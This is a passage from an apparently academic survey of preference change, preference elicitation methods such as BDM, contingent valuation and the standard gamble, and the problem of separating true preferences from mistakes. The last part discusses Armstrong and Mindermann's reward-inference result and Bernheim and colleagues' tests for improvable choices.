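A theory may be good even if it leaves some questions open. The word "tall" has borderline cases, but that doesn't mean no one is tall. If some informed versions of Nadia prefer the cottage and others prefer the flat, it may be true that neither is better for her.

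### Preferences that the policy itself changes

Nadia partly controls the order in which she learns things. Governments also change what people want, through schools, taxes and city design, and they have to evaluate these policies by somebody's preferences. Hargreaves Heap, in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics.

Climate policy is one example. VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* explains that economic analysis usually assumes people have fixed preferences for their current lifestyle. On that assumption, a policy that reduces meat consumption lowers their welfare, leaving aside the environmental benefits. Suppose people rate their present diet at 8 and a diet with little meat at 5, but after some years of a meat tax they rate the old diet at 6 and the new one at 7. The change of diet makes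 them 3 points worse off by their present tastes and 1 point better off by their later tastes. If the government does nothing, people will keep their present tastes and go on preferring their present diet, so either choice would look right to the people who lived with it.

Fabian and Dold (2025) propose a benchmark for nudges (changes in how options are presented, meant to steer people) that also change what people want. They would judge such nudges by "agentic" preferences, which people establish through learning and which are sufficiently stable, reasonable, autonomous and associated with "organismic well-being". Stability alone would not be enough, since both Nadias could end up with stable preferences. The well-being condition could do more to decide between them, but it introduces a standard beyond the preferences themselves. Someone who uses preferences as evidence can welcome that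 standard, but a constitutive theorist has to explain where it comes from.

Asking people how satisfied they are does not avoid the difficulty. *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation* (Berggren, 2026) models how institutions that foster personal development, such as education systems, can improve people's lives while lowering their reported satisfaction. Suppose people report the difference between how their lives are going and what they aspire to. Before a school opens, a woman's life rates 5 and she aspires to 5, so she reports 0. Afterwards, her life rates 7 but she aspires to 9, so she reports −2. This is the reverse of an adaptive preference, in which people lower their aspirations to match poor circumstances.

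Berggren recommends supplementing satisfaction surveys with measures of how people's expectations are changing and with indicators of meaning and personal growth. Data on expectations could show why the woman's answer fell, but not that her life had improved from 5 to 7. Showing that requires a broader standard of a good life, which somebody has to defend.

### Working with the determinate part

An investigator can keep the comparisons on which every acceptable version of the person agrees. On this rule, x is determinately better for Nadia than y if and only if every acceptable informed Nadia prefers x to y. The cottage and the flat stay unranked, but both are better than the house beside the motorway, so an adviser can safely rule that house out. If no version has circular preferences, the shared ranking isn't circular either, and when every version prefers x to y and y to z, every version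 also prefers x to z.

The rule works well only if the acceptable versions are well chosen. Adding a version can remove comparisons from the shared ranking but never add any. If the investigator admitted a version of Nadia whom a cult had taught to love traffic noise, the motorway house would no longer be determinately worst. Excluding her because she likes traffic would beg the question, but the investigator could avoid this by excluding her because the cult relied on lies or exhaustion. Brandt excluded prestige, rewards and punishments from his therapy for a similar reason.

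Investigators can also test whether the order of learning matters by giving similar people the same accurate material in randomly assigned orders and comparing their final rankings. If the groups agree, the order probably made little difference to that choice. If they still disagree after plenty of time to reconsider, more of the same material is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

Narrower questions are more likely to have determinate answers. At 78, Susan had to compare only two treatments, not every life open to her, and most informed versions of her might well agree on which was better.

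If a policy will change people's tastes, an analyst can evaluate it both by their present tastes and by the ones they will acquire. Suppose the environmental benefits of the meat tax are worth 4 points to each person, on the same scale as the diets. The tax then leaves each person 1 point better off by present tastes and 5 points better off by later ones, so the minister need not decide which tastes to use. If the benefits are worth only 2 points, the totals are −1 and +3, and the minister has to decide.

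## Collecting people's choices and answers

Nobody chooses under Harsanyi's or Brandt's ideal conditions, so a planner has to start from what people actually do and say. Economists and health researchers have several standard ways to elicit preferences, and each relies on assumptions about how people respond. Researchers found most of the failures below by asking for the same preference in two ways and getting two different answers.

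### Choices and prices

The simplest method is to watch what people choose. If Tom buys a mug for £4, knowing what he is getting, but would not buy it for £9, it is worth at least £4 and less than £9 to him. Such choices have real stakes, but they give only bounds and cover only the options he has been offered. They also look the same whether Tom had a preference or just had to pick something.

Experimenters often use the *Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method* to get an exact figure. Tom states the most he would pay for the mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than Tom's figure, he buys the mug at the price drawn. Otherwise, he doesn't buy it.

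Suppose the mug is worth £6 to Tom, and the price is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10. If he states £8 and the price is £7, he pays £7 for something worth £6 to him. If he states £4 and the price is £5, he misses a gain of £1. A false figure never helps him, because the figure he states affects whether he buys but not the price he pays. If he states b pounds, his average gain in pounds is (6b − b²/2)/10. This is £1.80 if he states £6, the true figure, and £1.60 if he states £4 or £8.

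The method assumes that Tom understands all this and cares enough to answer accurately. Stating £7 would cost him only 5p on average, so he has little reason to work out his figure to the nearest pound. The range of possible prices also should not affect the figure people state, but according to *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*, it does in a growing number of experiments. This may be because the range changes what people want at that moment, or because they misunderstand the rules.

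Experimenters can test for misunderstanding with *induced values*. They hand out tokens and promise to redeem each for a fixed sum, say £6, so they know what a token is worth to participants. Somebody who offers £7 for one has made a mistake, because people don't value the tokens for their own sake. *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind on the range of prices.

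Misunderstanding does not explain every anomaly. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Cason and Plott showed that confusion about the method can produce this gap. In *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary*, Bartling and colleagues identified which participants in their experiment understood the incentives, and concluded that the gap can also arise without confusion.

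### Health, risk and time

Health researchers need values for conditions that nobody buys or sells. The *standard gamble* works like the gamble that gave Susan's mastectomy a utility of 0.6. A person chooses between living with a condition and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her at once. The condition's value is the p at which she finds the two options equally good. In the time trade-off, which produced the dialysis figures in the previous section, she says how many years of life she would give up for full health, instead of what risk of death she would accept.

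The standard gamble assumes that people obey expected utility theory and treat probabilities as stated. The time trade-off, in its usual form, assumes that they care equally about every future year. Suppose a woman's true value for life on dialysis is 0.6. She treats a 30% risk of death as if it were 40%, so she is indifferent between dialysis and the gamble when it offers a 70% chance of full health, and the researcher records 0.7. She also cares half as much about years six to ten as about the first five. Ten years on dialysis are therefore worth 0.6 × (5 + 2.5) = 4.5 healthy years to her, so the time trade-off gives 0.45, even though her view of dialysis is the same in both cases.

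### Surveys about things nobody sells

*Contingent valuation* puts a price on things such as clean rivers. A researcher describes a change, how it would happen and how people would pay for it, then asks what the change is worth to them. In some surveys, respondents name an amount, while in others they say whether they would pay a given price. In the second kind, the researcher varies the price randomly between respondents and estimates the average value from how quickly the share of people who say yes falls as the price rises.

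In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several respects, usually including price. For example, patients might choose between clinics with different fees and waiting times. The analyst fits a utility function to their choices. If each extra week of waiting lowers utility by 0.2 and each extra pound in fees lowers it by 0.04, then waiting one week less is worth 0.2 / 0.04 = £5. This calculation assumes that patients considered both the fee and the wait, and that the analyst chose the right form for the function.

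Both kinds of survey can give people a reason to misreport. Suppose protecting a wetland is worth £20 a year to a resident. If she expects to pay little whatever she says, she can answer £200 to make the project more likely. If she expects a bill for whatever amount she states, she can answer £2 and hope that her neighbours are more generous. A yes-or-no vote on one project with a fixed charge removes both reasons to misreport, as long as a yes makes the project and the charge more likely together. Asking about several projects can again give her a reason to misreport, since she might reject an acceptable project in the hope of getting a better one.

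In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Christian Vossler and colleagues worked out when people have an incentive to make a series of such choices honestly, and ran a field experiment with decisions that ranged from financially binding to inconsequential. They concluded that people can answer truthfully if they think their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Telling people their answers are purely hypothetical therefore removes a reason to lie and a reason to be careful. *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms* adds that people may take cues from those around them and overstate what they would pay, since they face no penalty for it.

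### Preference reversals

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students chose between two bets in each pair, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize, and later priced each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Students much less often chose the long shot and then priced the safer bet higher.

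One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had seen these two bets:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Prices he stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 25/36 to lose 150 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36 to win 400 points | 1/36 to lose 100 | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose B all three times, although he always priced A higher. If he acted on these answers, a trader could sell him A for 550 points, swap it for B, and buy B back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 150 fewer points than he started with.

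Economists suspected that the students had not taken the task seriously. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) said they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They tightened the controls and paid one group according to its decisions. When participants chose the safer bet, their prices contradicted that choice 56% of the time without these incentives and 70% of the time with them. Later experimenters have replicated the pattern many times.

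In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) inferred how much people value bets from many repeated choices. If someone usually takes a bet over £5 but usually takes £6 over the bet, she values it at between £5 and £6. With values inferred this way, reversals largely disappeared. When the same people stated values directly, the usual pattern of reversals was strong, and they gave every bet a higher value than their choices implied. Most people's choices were therefore fairly consistent with one another, and so were their valuations, but the two did not match. Loomes and Pogrebna warn that a government relying on stated values could give priority to projects that citizens would reject in a direct choice.

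### Anchored prices

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, under a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Nearly all the students nevertheless offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one.

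The sensible ordering makes the error hard to see. An analyst with only one group's prices would find that people pay more for better products, and might conclude that they had well-defined values. The problem became visible only because people were randomly assigned an anchor (the number they considered first).

Later results are mixed. Oscar Bergman and colleagues (2010) replicated the effect at a smaller size. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only very weak anchoring for ordinary goods. In a larger experiment by Konstantinos Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), the anchor had no detectable effect on how people valued a bottle of wine. Arbitrary numbers can move stated prices, but a planner should not expect them to triple prices as they did for the keyboard.

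People may also be unsure whether something is good or bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec describe asking some students whether they would pay $2 to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would attend if paid $2. The students then learned that they would neither pay nor be paid. Of those first asked whether they would pay, 35% wanted to come, compared with 8% of those first offered money. The students seem to have relied on the question they were asked to judge whether the reading was a treat or a chore.

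### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia how much they would pay to cover oil ponds so that migratory birds wouldn't drown in them. They told separate groups that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average by only 10%.

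Critics took this as evidence that respondents were expressing a general wish to help rather than a particular value for the birds. Peter Diamond and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they found no significant difference in what people would pay to protect wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. But the bird survey also described the losses as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Respondents who noticed the percentages might reasonably have seen three small harms. The wilderness areas were also fairly similar in size.

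Richard Carson reviews the tests in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* and argues that insensitivity to scope is not typical of such surveys. Researchers who use them took the problem seriously, but blamed the way particular surveys were designed and administered. The debate later turned to how much answers should rise with scope. An expert panel convened by an American government agency had said that a survey would be unreliable if its answers didn't respond adequately to scope, but it didn't say how much response was adequate. Desvousges and two co-authors returned to this standard in 2012, and Chapman, Bishop and colleagues contested their argument in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016). According to the OECD, contingent valuation is still controversial after thousands of studies, and the economist Jerry Hausman has called it "hopeless".

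Researchers can also check a yes-or-no survey by varying its highest price. In another version of the bird study, the two highest prices were $250 and $1,000, and close to 30% of people said yes to each. When the researchers left out the answers at $1,000, the estimated average fell to 48% of its original level in one case and 34% in another. An estimate that depends so heavily on one implausible price is of little use to a planner deciding how much the birds are worth.

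Scope tests are more demanding when each person sees only one version. Someone who sees all three can easily offer more for more birds without a settled idea of what 2,000 birds are worth, just as Ariely's students offered more for the better wine.

### Noisy measurements or constructed preferences

These failures again raise doubt about whether Susan had any preference before somebody asked her. One view is that people have stable preferences, which the instruments measure with noise or bias. Another, which Slovic defends in later work, is that people often construct a preference when asked. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes a range of positions between these two, from people having a value for anything a researcher might ask about to people having only a few basic values and having to work out what those imply for unfamiliar things.

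Random error can make people's choices differ systematically from the values they state. Suppose everyone values a bet at £10, and the alternative is £8 for certain. When people state a value, their answers vary around £10 with a standard deviation of £2. When they choose, they are less careful, and the value they act on has a standard deviation of £4. If both kinds of error follow a bell curve, 16% of people will state a value below £8, but 31% will choose the certain £8. People seem more cautious when they choose, even though they all have the same stable preference.

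O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, built tests that allow for noise in people's responses. If errors are symmetric and unrelated to preferences, and preferences are also spread symmetrically, then choices and valuations can give different percentages, but the majority should favour the same option in both. Choices looked more cautious than valuations in 72% of 323 earlier experiments, but only 20% of the 323 violated the prediction about majorities by a statistically significant margin. In 424 newer experiments, the figures were 80% and 12%.

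The newer data also linked each person's choices to their own valuations, which allowed a stronger test. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. But choices looked more cautious than valuations in only about half the groups, and valuations looked more cautious in the rest. The assumption of bell-shaped distributions may partly explain the rejections, because the valuations were noticeably lopsided.

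Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, give strong evidence that the errors are not just random. They asked 252 people to value pairs of bets, such as a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3, in four formats, two in amounts of money and two in chances of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who prefers more money and better chances should rank the bets the same way in all four, but each format produced a different pattern. In the pair above, most participants favoured the 2% bet when they answered in money and the 20% bet when they answered in chances of winning.

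Shubatt and Yang still assume stable preferences. In their model, people find some bets hard to compare with some prices, and their valuations drift towards the range where the comparison is hardest. The difference between two valuations can still be informative if the tasks are equally difficult, but the level of a single valuation is suspect. Other recent work also points to difficulty. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) discusses research covering more than 30 experiments, in which people who were less sure of their answers responded less to changes in the stakes. Ryan Oprea (2024) found that people misvalue riskless payments described in the same complicated way as lotteries, and attributed familiar patterns in risky choice to complexity. Wakker (2025) replies that complexity helps explain the standard accounts of those patterns and does not replace them.

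The noise reading becomes untestable if a theorist may assume any noise at all. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that if errors only have to average zero, any pair of percentages fits stable preferences. Researchers therefore need to commit to a model of the errors before looking at the data, and then collect data on which the two readings differ:

- They could put the same question to the same people many times, in several formats and with long gaps. Random errors would average out and the formats would converge. If they do not converge, the errors are biased or the formats are creating different preferences.
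- They could make the comparison easier while keeping the options the same. On Shubatt and Yang's account, the disagreements should shrink. If preferences come from cues in the question, making the arithmetic easier should help much less.
- They could give people a random anchor, wait several weeks, and ask again with a different one. People with stable values should return to roughly the same figure. If the first anchor still affects their answers, it probably helped to form the value (or they remember what they said).

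Whether people already have preferences or construct them when asked probably depends on the subject. The choices in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiments were regular enough to suggest that people do have preferences between simple bets. The case for construction is much stronger when the subject is unfamiliar, such as a poetry reading that students had never thought about, and many of a planner's questions are about unfamiliar things.

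### When people cannot say

Incomplete preferences could also explain reversals. A student unsure what a long shot is worth could defend a wide range of prices, mostly above the price of the safer bet, because the top prize is large. If he picks a price from that range almost at random, he will often price the long shot higher than the safer bet. By the same reasoning, the opposite reversal should occur when people state probabilities instead of prices. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, measured how unsure people were and found both kinds of reversal.

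Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say directly that they could not rank two options. They asked 639 people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could prefer either gamble, rank them equally, or answer "I don't know". To encourage honesty, the researchers told participants that an algorithm would learn from their answers and later choose a gamble for them. The algorithm would ignore any question they had answered with "I don't know", so people had a reason to withhold answers they did not trust.

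About 39% of participants used this option at least once, but it accounted for only about 3% of all responses. Participants tended to use it when the two gambles were very different and to report indifference when they were more similar. When the researchers told people the exact probabilities, 37% still used the option, so uncertainty about the odds was not the main cause. In a separate treatment with missing payoffs and needlessly complicated formulas, 76% used it.

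The same participants also answered every question without the option of saying "I don't know". They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had reported when they had that option, and 95% of participants made at least one reversal. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal incompleteness that people did not report. But random slips could produce a similar percentage of participants with a reversal, since someone who expressed 44 strict preferences and slipped at random on 7% of them would have a 96% chance of at least one. Reversals were most common on the questions where other participants said they did not know, which is better evidence of unreported incompleteness, although people may also make more slips on hard questions.

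Studies with other designs have found more incompleteness. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) reports that when the odds were unclear, about half of the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. In an experiment described in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), some people could put off choosing. For most of those who did, hesitation accounted for more of the departure from standard theory than any inconsistency in their choices. If the experimenters had forced them to choose, an analyst might have mistaken that hesitation for irrationality.

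### A checklist for planners

A planner with a limited budget can still build four checks into a survey or experiment:

- Repeat some questions after a delay, in a new order, so that people are less likely to copy their earlier answers. The variation shows how far to trust any single answer.
- Vary the method. Ask the same people to choose between two options and to price each one, and report both rankings if they differ.
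- Vary the scope between separate groups, making the difference large and describing it in the same way to each group. Decide in advance how much the answers ought to change.
- Allow "don't know" as well as "equally good", and keep the two apart in the data. Ask some people the same questions without these options, to see how they choose when they have to.

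## Telling preferences from mistakes

A planner who has collected people's choices and answers must decide which to trust. When students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, at least one of the two responses misrepresented any stable ranking they had. The inconsistency did not show which one, because a choice depends on both what a person wants and how she decides, and an observer sees only the choice.

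### One pattern, several explanations

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a man called Joe, who can have cream cake or fruit at a cafeteria. Joe takes whichever the staff display more prominently, and would pay a little extra for it. Several combinations of a preference and a decision rule would make him behave this way:

| What Joe wants | How he decides | Display that serves him best |
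|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Gives in to temptation if the cake is in front | Fruit in front |
| Cake | Overlooks the cake if it is at the back | Cake in front |
| Whatever is in front | Takes what he wants | Either |
| Has no ranking | Takes the first thing he notices | His preferences leave this open |
| Whatever is at the back | Takes the opposite of what he wants | Neither |

Every row predicts exactly the same choices, so watching Joe for another year would not help the planner tell them apart. Nothing Joe does at the counter rules out even the last row, which sounds absurd. The planner could ask him whether he regrets the cake, but his answer is also behavior, and to interpret it the planner needs a view about when Joe's answers express what he wants.

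Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is completely general. They were asking whether a machine could learn what people want by observing them. Let π stand for everything a person would do in every possible situation. Let R be a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it, and let d be a decision rule, which turns any reward function into behaviour. A pair (d, R) fits the person if

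d(R) = π

Any reward function R is compatible with a person's behavior π, because her decision rule d could ignore R and always produce π. An observer who could predict her perfectly might therefore still know nothing about what she wants. Whatever the observer does on her behalf, the loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that three absurd pairs do extremely well:

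- The person wants nothing, and her decision rule is simply to do what she does.
- She wants, in each situation, exactly the action she takes, and always takes the action she most wants.
- She wants to avoid exactly the actions she takes, and always takes the action she least wants.

Each pair needs a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No pair that fits her behaviour can be much shorter, because running its decision rule on its reward function reproduces that behaviour. A realistic pair also has to record how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Suppose her behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, an absurd pair takes 1,010 and the realistic pair takes 1,200. The standard formal version of Occam's razor halves a theory's weight for every extra bit, so the realistic pair gets 2⁻¹⁹⁰ times the weight of the absurd one. The realistic pair is also about as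 simple as its exact opposite, in which she wants the reverse of everything and her decision rule works against what she wants.

Parts of this argument are less secure than the basic theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the realistic pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but give no precise test of reasonableness. They also argue, but do not prove, that realistic pairs need longer programs. Even with these gaps, the planner still has to get the assumption that Joe more or less pursues what he wants from somewhere other than Joe's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*, and infer that people must share some of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

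### What an assumption buys

Research on *identifiability* asks how much an observer can recover once some assumption is in place. A common one is that people are noisily rational, so that they choose better options more often but not always. In the usual version, the odds of choosing tea over coffee satisfy

ln(P(tea) / P(coffee)) = b × (u(tea) − u(coffee))

where b measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. If she takes tea 73% of the time, the left-hand side is about 1. That fits b = 1 with tea ahead by 1, b = 2 with tea ahead by 0.5, and b = −1 with coffee ahead by 1. Assuming that b is positive settles which drink she prefers. It does not settle by how much, but for a choice between the two drinks that may not matter.

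The assumption that errors are random fails when people err repeatedly in the same direction. If someone keeps choosing tea because the coffee machine is behind a door she has never noticed, an observer who assumes random errors will become more and more confident that she prefers tea. Some researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as excessive impatience, and estimated them together with the person's preferences. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases* (2019) takes a more flexible approach, starting from a noisily rational decision rule and adjusting it to fit systematic errors.

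Another approach is to learn the decision rule from cases where the preference is already known. In experiments with induced values, the experimenter sets what a token is worth to each participant, so any choice that departs from that worth shows something about how people decide. Applying the rule to other choices requires assuming that people make them the same way.

Examining how a person reached a decision might also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and stays in against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These opposite wishes lead to the same action through different calculations. An observer who could inspect the calculations might be able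 to tell which wish she had, provided the observer knew which parts of Alice's thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob.

### Keeping what the choices agree on

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that does not require the planner to guess anyone's decision rule. A choice situation consists of a set of options A and a frame f, such as the layout of the counter. Write C(A, f) for the options she is willing to choose in that situation, and let G be the collection of situations that the planner counts as welfare-relevant. Then x is unambiguously better for her than y if and only if

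y is not in C(A, f), for every (A, f) in G where A contains both x and y.

Ranking x above y means that she never chooses y when she could have x. This ranking cannot be circular as long as G includes at least one choice from every set of options. If ice cream beat pie, pie beat cake and cake beat ice cream, she would choose none of them from a menu of all three.

Suppose the cafeteria also sells stale sandwiches, which Joe never takes. Cake and fruit are both unambiguously better for him than a sandwich, but the criterion cannot rank them against each other, because his choice between them depends on the display. The criterion can also fail to rank a good against money. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for, while others chose between a mug and various sums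 of money. The median value was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers, although everyone faced the same possible outcomes. For a person with both values, a mug would be better than $3 and worse than $8, but the criterion could not rank it against $5.

The word "never" makes the criterion very cautious. If Joe picks up a sandwich by accident once in a thousand lunches, and the planner keeps that lunch in G, the sandwich is no longer unambiguously worse than anything else he could have chosen at that lunch. Adding frames can likewise remove rankings but not create any.

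Discarding choices has the opposite effect. Suppose a pillar hides the cake whenever the staff put fruit in front. If the planner discards those lunches because Joe did not know about the cake, cake becomes unambiguously better for him than fruit. Bernheim and Rangel would treat a situation as suspect if its frame impairs a person's ability to attend to information, process it, or carry out what she intends. Otherwise they tell the planner to accept the ambiguity. A planner could instead assign probabilities to which frame reveals Joe's preference, but would need a basis for them. How many options the criterion can rank therefore depends on how many choices the planner can show to be faulty.

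### Three kinds of fault

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice *improvable* if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's objectives and a perfect ability to optimize would have chosen differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a quick rule of thumb can be sensible for someone with little time, even if a planner with more time could do better.

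On their account, a person chooses an action x from a set X. Each action leads to a distribution of consequences F(x), and a function u ranks these distributions by her own objectives. The best choice is the x in X that makes u(F(x)) as large as possible. She can go wrong in three ways:

- *Characterization failure* is a misunderstanding of the options or their consequences, so that she has the wrong X or F in mind. She may think a fizzy drink contains no sugar.
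- *Judgement failure* is ranking consequences by some other function v, which does not express her objectives.
- *Optimization failure* is not finding or not choosing the best option by the criterion she is using. She may look only at the first two drinks on the shelf.

Judgement failure is easy to define but very hard to prove. Suppose a critic says that a woman drinks too much cola because she gives too little weight to her health. The critic might show that she cares about her health but never thinks of it when she is thirsty, that she underestimates the risk of diabetes, or that she does not know what living with diabetes is like. Each of these is a characterization failure rather than a judgement failure. If she accepts all the facts, has them in mind, and still thinks the cola is worth it, the critic has no further facts to show that she is mistaken.

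Harsanyi's drug addict differs from the cola drinker because he disapproves of his own behaviour when he thinks about it carefully. Someone who treats preferences as mere evidence of well-being could still say that the cola drinker weighs things wrongly, but would need an account of what makes her life go well that doesn't depend on her preferences.

A planner who only tests whether people understand the facts can also miss optimization failures. For example, a person who dislikes risk might save effort by comparing small bets only by their average payoff. She would understand every fact about the bets and still choose differently than she would if she thought harder.

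### Three tests of the same choices

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of detecting improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The first checks whether people can describe their options correctly. The second measures how confident they are in each choice. The third, *pattern matching*, gives people similar tasks that have a right answer. If their errors there resemble their behaviour in the original tasks, the analyst concludes that the original behaviour is an error too.

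The original tasks were choices between bags of coloured tickets. A participant might choose between $14 for certain and a 50% chance of $30. The certain sum was a dollar more than the gamble's average payoff in half the choices and a dollar less in the other half. A participant who cared only about average payoffs would have taken the certain sum half the time. Participants who had described their options before each choice took it 74% of the time.

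Other tasks cut both chances to a fifth, for instance a 20% chance of $14 and a 10% chance of $30. This multiplies the expected utility of each option by the same amount (counting $0 as zero utility), so a person who follows the theory should make the same choice as before. But people chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often, a pattern called the *common ratio effect*. Economists have long disagreed about whether these two patterns reflect preferences or errors.

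In the risk-free tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but participants had to work it out from a formula such as 0.5 × $30. Choosing between that and $14 is just arithmetic. The three tests gave these results:

| Test | Choices of the certain (or apparently "safe") option | Common ratio effect | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 75% if described correctly, 67% if not | 15 points, 8 points | Misunderstanding does not explain the patterns |
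| Confidence | 78% if confidence was 50 or more out of 100, 43% if lower | 19 points, −15 points | The choices that lack the patterns are suspect |
| Pattern matching | 76% in risky tasks, 64% in risk-free ones | 17 points, 14 points | The patterns are errors |

A planner who relied on stated confidence would therefore treat people as more risk-averse than their choices suggest, while one who relied on pattern matching would treat much of their risk aversion as confusion.

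In the risk-free tasks, where Bernheim and colleagues knew the right answers, the test of understanding missed about a quarter of the wrong choices, because the people who made them had described both options correctly. Some of these people may have distrusted their own arithmetic and chosen the amount that required none. The test probably misses more mistakes in risky tasks, where there is more to misunderstand than a list of payments.

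To find out what low confidence meant, Bernheim and colleagues recruited 600 more people and asked them to rate eight possible reasons for it. In half of the risky choices they examined, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky. People who took the gamble were unsure how it would turn out, but did not necessarily think they had decided badly. Only 22% of the choices had a top-rated reason that implied a better choice might have been possible, such as a misunderstanding or an unreliable shortcut. A more precisely worded question about confidence raised this to 38%. These figures rely on people's accounts of their own thinking, but so does any test based on stated confidence.

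The results of pattern matching had a simpler cause, which was mostly that many people thought the risk-free tasks were risky and applied their ordinary attitude to risk. In 12% of the risk-free tasks, participants described at least one bag as though the payment depended on which ticket came out. They then took the "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% otherwise. When experimenters showed a reminder in a red box that the task involved no risk, participants chose the "safe" option 56% of the time overall. In the tasks that really were risky, they still chose the certain sum about three-quarters of the time.

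Oprea, whose experiments with riskless payments used pattern matching, disputes this kind of explanation. He argues that people who fail comprehension questions are inattentive and take shortcuts in every task, and that feedback corrects their misunderstandings before the real choices begin. If inattention caused risk aversion, people who failed the questions should be more risk averse in the risky tasks. Bernheim and colleagues found that they were slightly less risk averse, although Oprea found that they were more so in his own data. Bernheim and colleagues also found that people who failed questions about the riskless tasks were more likely to misread those tasks later, despite the feedback.

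None of this proves that aversion to small risks is a genuine preference. A choice that passes a test is free only of the faults the test can detect. But it removes two reasons for calling the aversion an error, and it suggests how a planner should use each test. Failing to describe the options is a good reason to discard a choice. Low confidence is better treated as a prompt for another question, such as whether the person was unsure what the options were. Pattern matching needs a check that people have understood the comparison task. (Other researchers, such as Nielsen and Rehbeck, look for choices that break rules people say they accept.)

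### Is there a preference underneath?

Many economists hope to work out what people would have chosen without any errors, which is called *preference purification*. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized nudges, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker developed a numerical version for doctors who must decide for a patient who can't be consulted. They use the patient's earlier answers about hypothetical treatments to estimate how far she distorts probabilities and exaggerates losses, then remove both effects. The woman described earlier treated a 30% risk of death as 40%, so the standard gamble put the value of life on dialysis at 0.7. Their method would correct this to 0.6. A woman who treats probabilities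 accurately and values life on dialysis at 0.7 would give the same answer. The correction therefore relies on an estimate of the patient's distortion from her other answers, and on the assumption that expected utility theory describes how she ought to choose.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as an *inner rational agent* trapped in a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts before they become choices. Without accusing economists of believing this literally, they object that purification works only if it is true in effect, and that no psychological theory explains how the inner agent would arrive at its preferences.

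To test the idea, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise just like Joe. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Perhaps no fact or rule of logic determines how to weigh health against enjoyment. He might then take whichever food is in front, as Joe does, without making any error. If he thought rationality required a fixed ranking, he could invent one, but there would be little reason to treat it as Joe's ranking.

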